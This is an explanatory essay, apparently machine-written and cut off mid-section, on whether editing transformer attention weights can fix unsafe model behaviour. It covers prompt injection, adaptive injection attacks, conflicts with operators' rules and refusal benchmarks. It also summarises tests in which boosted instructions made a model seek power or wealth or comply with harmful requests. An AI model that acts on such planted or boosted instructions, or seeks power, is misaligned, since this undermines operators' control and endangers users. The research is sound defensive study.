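# Can Editing Attention Weights Be Trusted to Fix Unsafe Model Behaviour?

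## How attention weights work and how they can be edited

Attention weights are numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. They set how much each earlier piece of the text contributes to the next step of the computation. They are part of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A model computes new attention weights for every input, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can make an attention edit, which means intercepting the weights and substituting others.

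Researchers have tried attention edits against several kinds of unsafe or unreliable behaviour. A chatbot may drop an operator's rule when a user's request conflicts with it. An assistant that reads web pages may follow a command that a stranger planted in one of them (prompt injection). Models also make claims that their source documents do not support (hallucination), and they reproduce social biases. The proposed remedy is similar each time. It gives the right text more attention, or the wrong text less, and leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged. Those parameters are also called weights, but an attention weight is a share between 0 and 1 that lasts for only one step of one computation.

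### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its results to the vectors it received, so a token's vector accumulates the results of every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

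The attention part has many heads running in parallel. The original translation model had eight heads per layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in all. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three trained matrices to produce three shorter vectors. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that token, the key encodes what kind of information the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. To calculate how much token i should draw on an earlier token j, the head multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is then scaled to give the attention logit for that pair, which is higher when the query and key match better.

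Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of one query or key (64 in their model). QKᵀ is the table of all the query-key products. These products tend to grow with d: if the entries of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance d. Dividing by √d undoes this, and keeps the softmax out of a range where training barely makes progress. The softmax then turns each row of logits into shares. Writing s for a logit and a for an attention weight,

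a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / sum over all k of exp(s(i, k))

Every weight is positive and each row sums to 1. Multiplying the weights by V gives the head's output, a weighted average of the value vectors. Language models add a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity. Since e to the minus infinity is zero, later tokens get zero weight and don't contribute to the output.

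Queries and keys determine where a head's information comes from, and values determine what the head passes on. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting heads, gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, at the word "gleam", one head attended to the line break after the earlier word "dream". The query and key matched on the vowel sound at the end of a line, but the head copied only the line break. An attention edit can make a head attend to a different token, but it cannot change what kind of information the head copies from that token.

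### What an edit does to the weights

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, describe attention edits with a general template. If S is the table of logits and T is any change to it, the edited weights are softmax(T(S)) in place of softmax(S). In the commonest case T adds a constant B to the logits of some chosen tokens. Because e^(s+B) equals e^B times e^s, this multiplies the unnormalised weight of each chosen token by e^B. The softmax then divides everything by a new total. If the chosen tokens together held a share p, their new share is

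p · e^B / (1 + p(e^B − 1))

and every other token's share shrinks by the same factor, 1 / (1 + p(e^B − 1)). A positive B boosts the chosen tokens and a negative B suppresses them. A B of minus infinity masks them altogether, exactly as the causal mask does. Adding the same B to every logit changes nothing, since it cancels in the division.

Some methods multiply the finished weights by a factor m and rescale them, while others add a bias B to the logits. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the same operation, with B = log m. The best-known boosting methods, PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost, differ in which heads they edit and how they set B.

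Suppose a prompt has four parts: an instruction, a user's question, a document and a first token that only marks the start of the text. One head gives them weights of 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, respectively. The table lists the weights after each of three different edits, rounded to two decimal places.

| Edit | Instruction | Question | Document | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
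| Instruction multiplied by 9 (B ≈ 2.2) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Document masked | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Temperature halved | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the instruction's weight by 9 brings the total to 1.80, and dividing every weight by 1.80 brings the total back to 1. The instruction ends up with half of the head's attention. The question and the document each lose 44% of their share, even though the edit didn't change their weights directly. If the document holds the fact that the answer depends on, the edit has made that fact harder to use. Guardieiro and colleagues call the resulting failure over-focus, meaning that the model follows the instruction but neglects the request.

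The size of the loss depends on how much weight the head already put on the instruction. The same B raises a weight of 0.01 to 0.08 and reduces the weights on everything else by about 7%, but it raises a weight of 0.50 to 0.90 and reduces the others by 80%. A method that applies one B across a whole model therefore makes both small and large changes at once, in thousands of heads. The changes also compound, because the next layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that the edit has already altered. The arithmetic is exact for one head in one layer, but it does not predict the model's final answer.

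Masking and temperature also have side effects. Masking the document redistributes its 0.30 to the other parts in proportion to their existing weights, so most of it goes to the question. Temperature is a number t that divides every logit before the softmax. *Learning to Focus* (2025) explains that values above 1 flatten the weights and values below 1 sharpen them. Sharpening favours the text that already has the most weight, which in the example is the question. The instruction falls from 0.10 to 0.03, so temperature is a poor way to strengthen an instruction that gets too little attention.

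Passages compete for attention even in an unedited model. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled long prompts with one passage that answered a question and many that did not. In their worked example with 100 of these distractors, making 10% of them closely related to the question cuts attention to the correct passage by 76%. The related passages have logits nearly as high as the correct one, so a few of them make up most of the total that the softmax divides by. Accuracy also fell steeply at first, with 58% of the total decline in one test of Qwen2.5-7B coming with the first tenth of related distractors. Results like this are a large part of why boosting looks attractive, since they show that text a model needs can lose influence merely because similar text is nearby.

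All these edits act on softmax weights, and some new models have fewer of them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use linear attention. A linear layer compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory without keeping a separate weight for each one, so an edit to softmax weights could reach only the other 24 layers.

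### Attention sinks

In real models, the first token often receives more attention than any other, even though it looks like padding in the example. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this while trying to save memory, and in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* they named such tokens attention sinks. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues explain that the softmax makes a head's attention shares sum to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, its attention has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are visible from every later position.

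Sinks are large and widespread. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other common models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of heads in the 405-billion-parameter model.

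A head can put a large weight on the sink and still add almost nothing to the running total, because the value vector there is usually close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector was the smallest they plotted. They argue that attending to the first token in this way keeps the vectors of different tokens from blurring into one another as successive layers mix them. When they removed the first token from Gemma's input, changing a single word ("greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' vectors much more than it had with that token present. When they removed the fixed starting token from small models they had trained with one, the prediction error on new text rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

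This complicates the four-part example. A more typical head might put 0.80 of its attention on the first token (the sink), 0.02 on the instruction, 0.10 on the question and 0.08 on the document. If the instruction's weight is multiplied by 9, most of its gain comes from the sink, which drops to 0.69, and the question loses only about 14% of its share. But the combined share of the three parts that carry real content rises from 0.20 to 0.31. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head may then write noticeably more into the running total than it learned to in training. A boost can therefore partly activate heads that would otherwise have stayed idle for that input.

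Some attention sinks carry information, and looking at the attention weights alone is not enough to identify them. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern in models that process images. One kind had negligible values and did nothing. The other had values of ordinary size, and heads used it to copy shared information to many positions. Setting the value of a sink of the first kind to zero made little difference, but blocking attention to it was disruptive, presumably because the attention then had to land on tokens with real content. Language models may differ in the details, though *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites work on models that handle both images and text in which the sink carried global information that shaped the output.

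### Interventions that leave the attention weights alone

Several other methods work inside the same machinery, and papers often compare them with attention edits or combine them. The simplest scales a head's output after the averaging step. In the example, halving the output leaves the mix at 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 and halves the contribution of all four parts together. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built this into training: each head got a learned gate that could shrink its output depending on the input. With a direct way to stay quiet, the heads largely gave up their sinks, and the first token's average share fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. (The word gate causes some confusion here, because other researchers use it for learned biases on the attention logits, which are attention edits.)

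Zeng and colleagues scale the value vectors instead. A model caches the keys and values of its prompt so that it need not recompute them for each new token. Their method, V-Steer, enlarges the cached values of a privileged instruction and shrinks those of a conflicting one, in heads where the conflicting text has more influence on the first word of the answer. They give two reasons for preferring this to editing attention weights. First, V-Steer is faster because it changes the cache once. Fast attention software never stores the full table of weights, so editing them requires a different method, which can make generation up to 2.4 times slower. Second, scaling one token's value leaves every other token's contribution unchanged, since no softmax follows.

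That second advantage is smaller than it sounds. If the instruction's value is multiplied by 9 in the original example, the four contributions are 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 times the original value vectors. These proportions are the same as after the attention edit, so the head's output points in the same direction, but it is 1.8 times as long. The question's contribution stays the same size in absolute terms but shrinks just as much relative to the instruction's. The two edits differ in how strongly this head counts beside the other heads and the running total.

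Scaling a cached key multiplies the logit, which changes the attention weights, so it also counts as an attention edit. It is less predictable than adding B, because enlarging the key of a token with a negative logit lowers that token's weight. Even so, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that scaling keys worked better than scaling values at every strength it compared, but did not establish why.

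Activation steering alters the model's internal vectors. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2023 that took the difference between a model's vectors on two opposing prompts and added it during generation; a 2024 refinement averaged such differences over many examples. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a well-known variant, inference-time intervention, which adds offsets to the outputs of selected heads to make answers more truthful. This leaves the attention weights in that layer unedited but shifts attention in later layers, where queries and keys are computed from the altered vectors. Steering and attention editing therefore differ in where the change enters the model.

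Retraining changes a model's parameters, and the change applies to all inputs until someone reverses it. Methods range from full fine-tuning to small add-on modules, such as the adapters and low-rank updates that *MetaSteer* (2026) lists. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as a form of adaptation separate from retraining and prompting, and recommends it when a change has to be targeted, temporary or interpretable. Attention edits can clearly be targeted and temporary, but much of the dispute is about whether they are interpretable.

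### What trust in a safety fix requires

A fix deserves trust if it changes the behaviour it targets, leaves other behaviour intact, works on new inputs and withstands people who try to defeat it. The change in the target behaviour is the easiest of these to check, if the comparison is fair. The edited model should beat the same model given the same instruction in its prompt but no edit. Guardieiro and colleagues include this baseline and also score whether the answers remain fluent and relevant, which matters because a model can avoid breaking any rule by refusing every request.

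New inputs are a harder test because the heads and the value of B were chosen using particular examples. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that on AxBench, a large comparison of steering methods, existing activation steering methods often did worse than plain prompting and generalised poorly to unseen concepts, which is a reason for caution about attention edits too. The paper's own method was the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, so the weakness may not be permanent, but each new method needs to be tested for it.

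A model can look safe until someone makes a serious attempt to attack it, so resistance to attack needs separate evidence. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with no added defence. None of the fixed prompt injections in a standard benchmark succeeded, but when they trained another model to write injections against GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of those succeeded. Attacks developed against the specific system being tested are called adaptive attacks, and tests that use only fixed attacks provide little evidence of resistance to them.

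There are three views on whether attention edits can meet these demands. Supporters hold that attention determines which text controls the answer, so shifting it towards the legitimate instruction is a direct and adjustable repair. Sceptics reply that attention weights do not reliably show why a model acts as it does, so an edit may change the output without removing the cause of the unsafe behaviour. The middle view is that a trained limit on attention to untrusted text can be a useful defence against prompt injection, where something outside the model already marks which text to distrust, but is not a general cure for unsafe behaviour. The learned attention gates of Shilov and colleagues fit this view.

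## The case for: attention decides which text governs the answer

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so an instruction can influence an answer only through the attention it receives. People who build attention edits base their case on this fact and on a common failure in which the instruction is clear but the answer follows some other text. Zeng and colleagues examined a conflict in which the operator wanted English and the user wanted French. The model began its answer with "Je", and when it chose that word, it attended mainly to the user's request and much less to the operator's rule, especially in the later layers.

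Models can also become less reliable at following an instruction when nothing conflicts with it. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) gave models a list of formatting rules once, then made five requests in a row. Accuracy in following the rules fell by 18.2% on average over the conversation, while the text after the rules grew. With an attention edit that maintained the rules' share of attention, the drop was 9.3%.

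Wording the instruction more forcefully, instead of editing attention, often works badly. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, put asterisks around a request for output in JSON, a standard data format. LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, then produced valid JSON 19% of the time, down from 60% without the asterisks. Zeng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the operator's message, but compliance never rose above 32%, and almost exactly the same heads favoured the user's text as before. Supporters of attention edits conclude that verbal emphasis only adds more text competing for attention, whereas an edit directly changes how much attention each piece of text gets.

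### Three ways to strengthen an instruction

PASTA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, reduces the weight of everything outside a highlighted passage. In each head that it edits, the new weights are

a′(i, j) = a(i, j) / C if token j is highlighted

a′(i, j) = α · a(i, j) / C if it is not

C is chosen so that the weights sum to 1, and α is 0.01. After rescaling, cutting the weights on the other text to a hundredth has the same effect as multiplying those on the highlighted text by 100, which corresponds to a bias B of about 4.6. Zhang and colleagues advise against setting α to zero, because the edited heads would then lose access to the rest of the prompt.

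An edit this strong has to be confined to certain heads. To find them, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, edited one head at a time and ranked the heads by the resulting performance. They kept only heads that ranked near the top on every task, and got the best results on LLaMA-7B with between 50 and 100 of its 1,024 heads. Editing these heads gave an average score of 95.5 over the four tasks, compared with 67.3 for a plain prompt and 73.5 for a prompt with three worked examples. When they left the tested task out of the head selection, which is a fairer test for a new use, the average was 85.9, still well above both prompts.

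SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor, needs no search for heads. It works in every head and layer, but only where the instruction's share p is below a target q. There it adds

B = log(q / p)

to the logits of the instruction's tokens. Where p is already at or above q, it does nothing. The new share is q / (1 + q − p), which always lies between q / (1 + q) and q. With a target of 0.10, for example, a head that gave the instruction less than that ends up giving it between 0.091 and 0.10. The guaranteed minimum is therefore slightly below the nominal target.

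InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, is simpler still. It adds the same B to the instruction's logits in every head of every layer:

s′(i, j) = s(i, j) + B if token j belongs to the instruction

All other logits stay the same. Guardieiro and colleagues chose B separately for each task by trying multipliers (e^B) from 1 to 20 on held-out examples.

The table shows what these formulas do to heads that start with different shares of attention on the instruction. The two SpotLight targets are 0.10, which Venkateswaran and Contractor used throughout their main tests, and 0.30, the top of the range Guardieiro and colleagues searched when tuning SpotLight for their comparison.

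| Share before the edit | PASTA, in a selected head | SpotLight, target 0.10 | SpotLight, target 0.30 | InstABoost, multiplier 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The evidence on which heads to edit appears contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that editing all of LLaMA-7B's heads with PASTA produced worse JSON than not editing at all, while SpotLight and InstABoost edit all heads and improve results. The strength of the edits probably explains the difference. PASTA's hundredfold boost overwhelms nearly everything else in the heads it edits, so applying it to every head is a far more drastic change than either of the later methods makes.

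SpotLight and InstABoost differ in which heads they change most. SpotLight makes its largest corrections in heads that gave the instruction almost no attention, perhaps because they serve another function. With a target of 0.30, it multiplies an attention share of 0.01 by 30 before rescaling. InstABoost barely affects such heads and has its main effect where the model was already using the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues object that a fixed target can leave too little attention for the user's request. The objection has some merit, but in a head that starts at 0.10 or 0.50, their own method, InstABoost, leaves less for the request than SpotLight. The arithmetic can't settle which method is safer, so the choice depends on tests.

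InstABoost has a speed advantage over SpotLight. A constant bias can be set without knowing the existing weights, and *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes it as compatible with fast attention software. SpotLight must measure p before setting B. Venkateswaran and Contractor recorded response times 3% to 33% longer with SpotLight, depending on the model and task.

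### Instruction following as competition between rules

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works, building on a model of rule-following from *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024). *Logicbreaks* treats a prompt as a set of facts and "if-then" rules. In one example, from the video game Minecraft, sheep give wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. Starting from a sheep and a log, a reasoner applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. This system is propositional Horn logic.

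Xue and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can apply rules step by step. At each step, attention selects the rules that currently apply, the head adds up their conclusions, and the feed-forward part rounds the result to true or false. Guardieiro and colleagues divide the rules into those that come from the instruction and those that come from the user's request, the documents and the model's own earlier steps. The instruction fails when one of its rules applies but competing rules determine the next step.

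Suppose that m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step. Without an edit, each rule gets the same weight, 1 / (m + k). After a boost of B, the weights are

e^B / (m e^B + k) for each instruction rule

1 / (m e^B + k) for each competing rule

To overturn a fact, competing text must push its value across a fixed threshold. Because the boost has reduced the weight of that text, the text must push harder. The minimum strength it needs goes up by the factor

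(m e^B + k) / (m + k)

Suppose there are two instruction rules, eight competing rules and a multiplier of 9. Each instruction rule now has nine times the weight of each competing rule, but competing text needs only (18 + 8) / 10 = 2.6 times its former strength to govern the answer.

The factor gets close to 9 only when most of the rules that apply are instruction rules. With two instruction rules, a multiplier of 9 and 98 competing rules, it falls to 116 / 100 = 1.16. This matters for long answers because the theory counts each of the model's earlier steps as a competing rule. By about the hundredth step, nearly all of the added protection is gone, even if the user has supplied no rules.

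Guardieiro and colleagues proved that this factor applies to two kinds of failure: erasing a true fact and inserting an unsupported one. They have a different and weaker bound for a third kind, in which competing text cancels the conclusion of an instruction rule. If k is large enough, that bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. This is a problem for a safety argument, because a user's message that neutralises an operator's rule looks most like the third kind.

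The theory also explains over-focus, because a boost weakens useful context just as much as a hostile message. In the example, both lose influence by a factor of 2.6. A conclusion counts as true only if its value reaches 2/3, and one context rule contributes μ / (m e^B + k), where μ is a fixed scale for how strongly the head writes conclusions. If μ is 10, the boost cuts that contribution from 1.0 to 0.38, so the fact the rule supports no longer counts as true. The largest multiplier e^B that keeps the fact is 3.5, which gives a protection factor of only 1.5.

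PASTA produced a failure of this type in GPT-J, another early open model. The share of answers that followed the instruction to use valid JSON rose from 29% to 92%, but the share that also gave the person's correct occupation fell from 25% to 19%.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs require every applicable rule to have exactly the same logit and every other rule's logit to be lower by at least a gap λ. B must be smaller than λ, since otherwise the boost would bring in parts of the instruction that don't apply. Each rule's value vector must also carry its conclusion at the common scale μ, and the prompt must not exceed a maximum length.

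Real models meet these conditions loosely at best. Their logits vary continuously, and in most heads the highest weight goes to the first token, which is an attention sink, not a rule. If a head gives the instruction 2% of its attention, a multiplier of 9 reduces the influence of everything else by a factor of only 1.16. Value vectors also differ in size, and thousands of heads use one another's outputs across many layers. Guardieiro and colleagues chose B by its score on validation examples because nobody can determine λ for a language model as the proof uses it.

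Propositional Horn logic leaves out much of what operators ask for. For example, "Never reveal any customer's address" applies to all customers, but the logic has no direct way to express "all". Xue and colleagues also restrict their model to rules written in the prompt, which excludes anything a model learned in safety training. They call the connection between their theory and large language models "only correlational" and warn against drawing definite conclusions from it.

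Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer that had learned to solve rule problems of this kind. As they increased B, competing text had to appear more times before it made the transformer lose a fact or skip a rule. Accuracy on problems without such text hardly changed, falling from 99.6% with no boost to 99.3% at B = 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. So the main prediction holds in a trained network as well as in a hand-built one, although this network handled only rules. For language models, the theory gives reason to expect that a moderate boost helps and a large one does harm, but its factors do not estimate how much protection a deployed chatbot would gain.

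### Results on fifteen tasks

The broadest test of InstABoost used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Guardieiro and colleagues gave the model an instruction for each of 15 tasks and compared its success with and without the attention edit. Six tasks required the model to express an emotion, and four "persona" tasks required it to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth. Two tested question answering, and one asked for a non-toxic continuation of a sentence. In the remaining two, the boosted instruction told the model to comply with harmful requests. Those two concern misuse, so the table leaves them out and gives average success rates for the other 13.

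| Task group | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstABoost clearly improved on the instruction alone for emotion, raising success from 0.50 to 0.92 for fear, from 0.60 to 0.94 for sadness and from 0.38 to 0.66 for joy. It could not improve on surprise because the instruction alone had succeeded every time. The persona gain is smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. SpotLight did better than InstABoost on emotion but worse than the plain instruction in the other three groups, and its answers became less relevant at higher strengths. Attention edits look good beside activation steering, their main alternative, because none of the steering methods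 in the comparison matched the instruction alone in any of these groups.

InstABoost's consistency is partly due to how Guardieiro and colleagues tuned it. The range of multipliers included 1, which leaves the model unedited, so they could select no edit if no boost helped. PASTA had a fixed strength, and SpotLight's lowest target was 0.10, so neither could always be set to make no edit. InstABoost's tie with the plain instruction on question answering is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the method is harmless.

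The tasks where boosting attention didn't help matter more for safety than those where it did. On toxicity, the instruction alone raised success from 0.05 to 0.64. Boosting attention to it gave 0.62, a drop of two sentences out of 100 that is well within the margin of error. But if the remaining toxic continuations had come from too little attention to the instruction, the boost should have fixed some of them. Boosting also gave no gain on either question-answering test, one of factual recall and one of resistance to common misconceptions. This is easier to explain, because an instruction to answer correctly doesn't contain the answer, so giving it more weight adds no knowledge.

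A supporter can fairly reply that boosting is meant for instructions that lose out to other text, and that a model that lacks a fact has a different problem. But this reply narrows the claim. Toxicity and false answers are the harms in this test that safety teams would most want to reduce, and InstABoost reduced neither. The persona score measures success in making the model seek power or wealth, which the unedited model did in 16% of cases without an instruction. The score therefore shows that boosting can strengthen an undesirable trait on request. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test whether boosting an instruction against power-seeking would weaken it.

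### Conflicting instructions and refusals

Direct conflicts between instructions are a better test of the supporters' central claim, and they provide stronger evidence for it. Zeng and colleagues used a benchmark in which the operator's message conflicts with the user's, and a program checks which one the answer follows. Unedited models followed the operator less than 18% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues edited attention to boost the operator's text and suppress the user's, the models followed the operator 58% to 79% of the time, depending on the setting. Zeng and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had no reason to favour attention edits, and they tuned both methods with the same procedure and budget.

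Their own method, which scales value vectors, did better in every setting. That fits their analysis, in which a token's direct contribution through a head depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Attention is therefore a powerful control over which instruction the model follows, though not the only one. An edit strengthens whatever text someone has marked, whether or not that text should have authority, and Zeng and colleagues note that InstABoost alone does not guarantee the correct order of authority.

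Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. SpotLight improved all seven on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose from 0.42 to 0.53 for the smallest model and from 0.49 to 0.55 for the largest. With ten instructions per prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.28. These gains on larger models make it less likely that boosting only compensates for the weaknesses of small ones.

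SpotLight also helped on HotpotQA, a benchmark where each answer depends on two facts spread among ten paragraphs. Qwen2.5 7B gave exactly the right answer 58% of the time with SpotLight, up from 52% without it. The prompt contained the necessary facts, unlike in InstABoost's question-answering tests, and Venkateswaran and Contractor had marked them for emphasis. The result supports the idea that attention limits how well a model uses its sources. In ordinary use, though, a person or another system would first have to find the right passages, which is much of the difficulty.

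To test refusals, Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote operator messages that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. SpotLight then boosted the model's attention to that list. On WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful requests, refusals of any kind increased by 6.2% on average over the seven models, and refusals in the prescribed words increased by 9.7%. On CoCoNot, another set of requests that a model should decline, the increases were 4% and 10%. The increase in refusals of any kind matters most for safety, because a model that already refused and now uses the prescribed words follows the operator's instructions more closely but doesn't withhold anything new. The two measures differed widely for Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak, where refusals of any kind increased by 9.4% and refusals in the prescribed words increased by 28.3%.

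Both benchmarks include harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention in a speech. SpotLight answered about 2% more of these on WildJailbreak and 2% fewer on CoCoNot, so at a target of 0.10 it refused more harmful requests with little effect on harmless ones. PASTA did much worse, and made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless question in WildJailbreak. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's target, refusals of harmful requests increased further but answers to harmless ones fell markedly, which is the over-focus expected under the rule-competition theory.

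## The case against: attention weights do not reliably show why a model acts

Supporters of attention edits treat a model's attention weights as evidence of what went wrong. When a model followed a user's request for French over the operator's rule, for example, they concluded that the rule needed more attention. Sceptics object to this inference because a large attention weight often has little to do with the output. If the weights are a poor guide to the cause of unsafe behaviour, an edit based on them may change the wrong thing or have no effect.

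The dispute began in 2019 over the narrower question of whether attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, meaning that they show what actually produced it and don't just offer a plausible account. Most of the early experiments used small text classifiers and are outdated as evidence about current chatbots. But several of the reasons for their results follow from the arithmetic of attention, which hasn't changed.

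### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied classifiers built on an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design common before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Theirs read each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer used the average to make a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive. Researchers then often displayed the weights as a heatmap and presented the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction.

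Jain and Wallace argued that if attention heatmaps correctly showed why a model made a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction.

To check the first, they used gradients, which measure how strongly a prediction responds to a small change in each word's input. They ranked the words of each text by gradient and by attention, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film review sentences, the average correlation was about 0.40, which means the two rankings put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for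 the other. A much simpler model, which processed each word separately before averaging, reached 0.69 on SST.

*Attention is not Explanation* tested whether changing the attention weights would change a model's predictions. It kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times for each text. Predictions often barely changed, even in texts where one word had held most of the attention. It also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights picked out "waste" and the alternative weights picked out "was", yet both gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. A heatmap of either set of weights would look like an explanation, but they can't both show why the model made its prediction.

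Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words determined the diagnosis, and taking attention away from them changed the prediction a great deal. Attention seems to matter most when only a few tokens contain the evidence.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance and that many irrelevant words could lower their correlation with attention weights. But noise from irrelevant words should have lowered the correlation in every comparison, and gradients still correlated fairly well with the effects of deleting one word at a time. Attention weights correlated less well with both gradients and the deletion results.

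In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. On four datasets, they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, which is the same operation as masking a token. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither this nor removing a randomly chosen weight changed the decision. They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Ranking by attention did better than a random order, and Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

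### What the weights leave out

The most direct reason for these failures is that a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which the weight does not measure. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both in BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. BERT puts a separator token after each passage, and that token often receives very large weights. Its value vectors tended to be smaller when its weights were larger (the rank correlation was −0.69), so it contributed little to the head's output. Large weights and small value vectors also offset each other in attention sinks.

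Attention weights were most misleading for separators and punctuation, where they were highest, but they were also somewhat misleading for ordinary words. BERT gave common words smaller value vectors than rare ones but did not give them smaller attention weights, so anyone who read only the weights would have overestimated how much BERT used words like "the". In a typical head, vector lengths varied by about 22% around their average, so the weights were still informative for most tokens.

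Even the length of a value vector is not enough, because two vectors of the same length can push the output in opposite directions. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly what this means for a classifier with one attention layer. For a single head, the gradient of the prediction with respect to token t's input vector is

a(t) · [ Wᵥᵀ w + (w · (v(t) − v̄) / √d) Wₖᵀ q ]

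Here a(t) is the attention weight, v(t) is the token's value vector and v̄ is the head's output, the weighted average of all the values. Wᵥ and Wₖ are the trained matrices that produce the values and keys, q is the query and w holds the weights of the final layer. The first term is the token's effect through its value. The second term arises because changing the token also changes its key, and therefore how much attention it gets.

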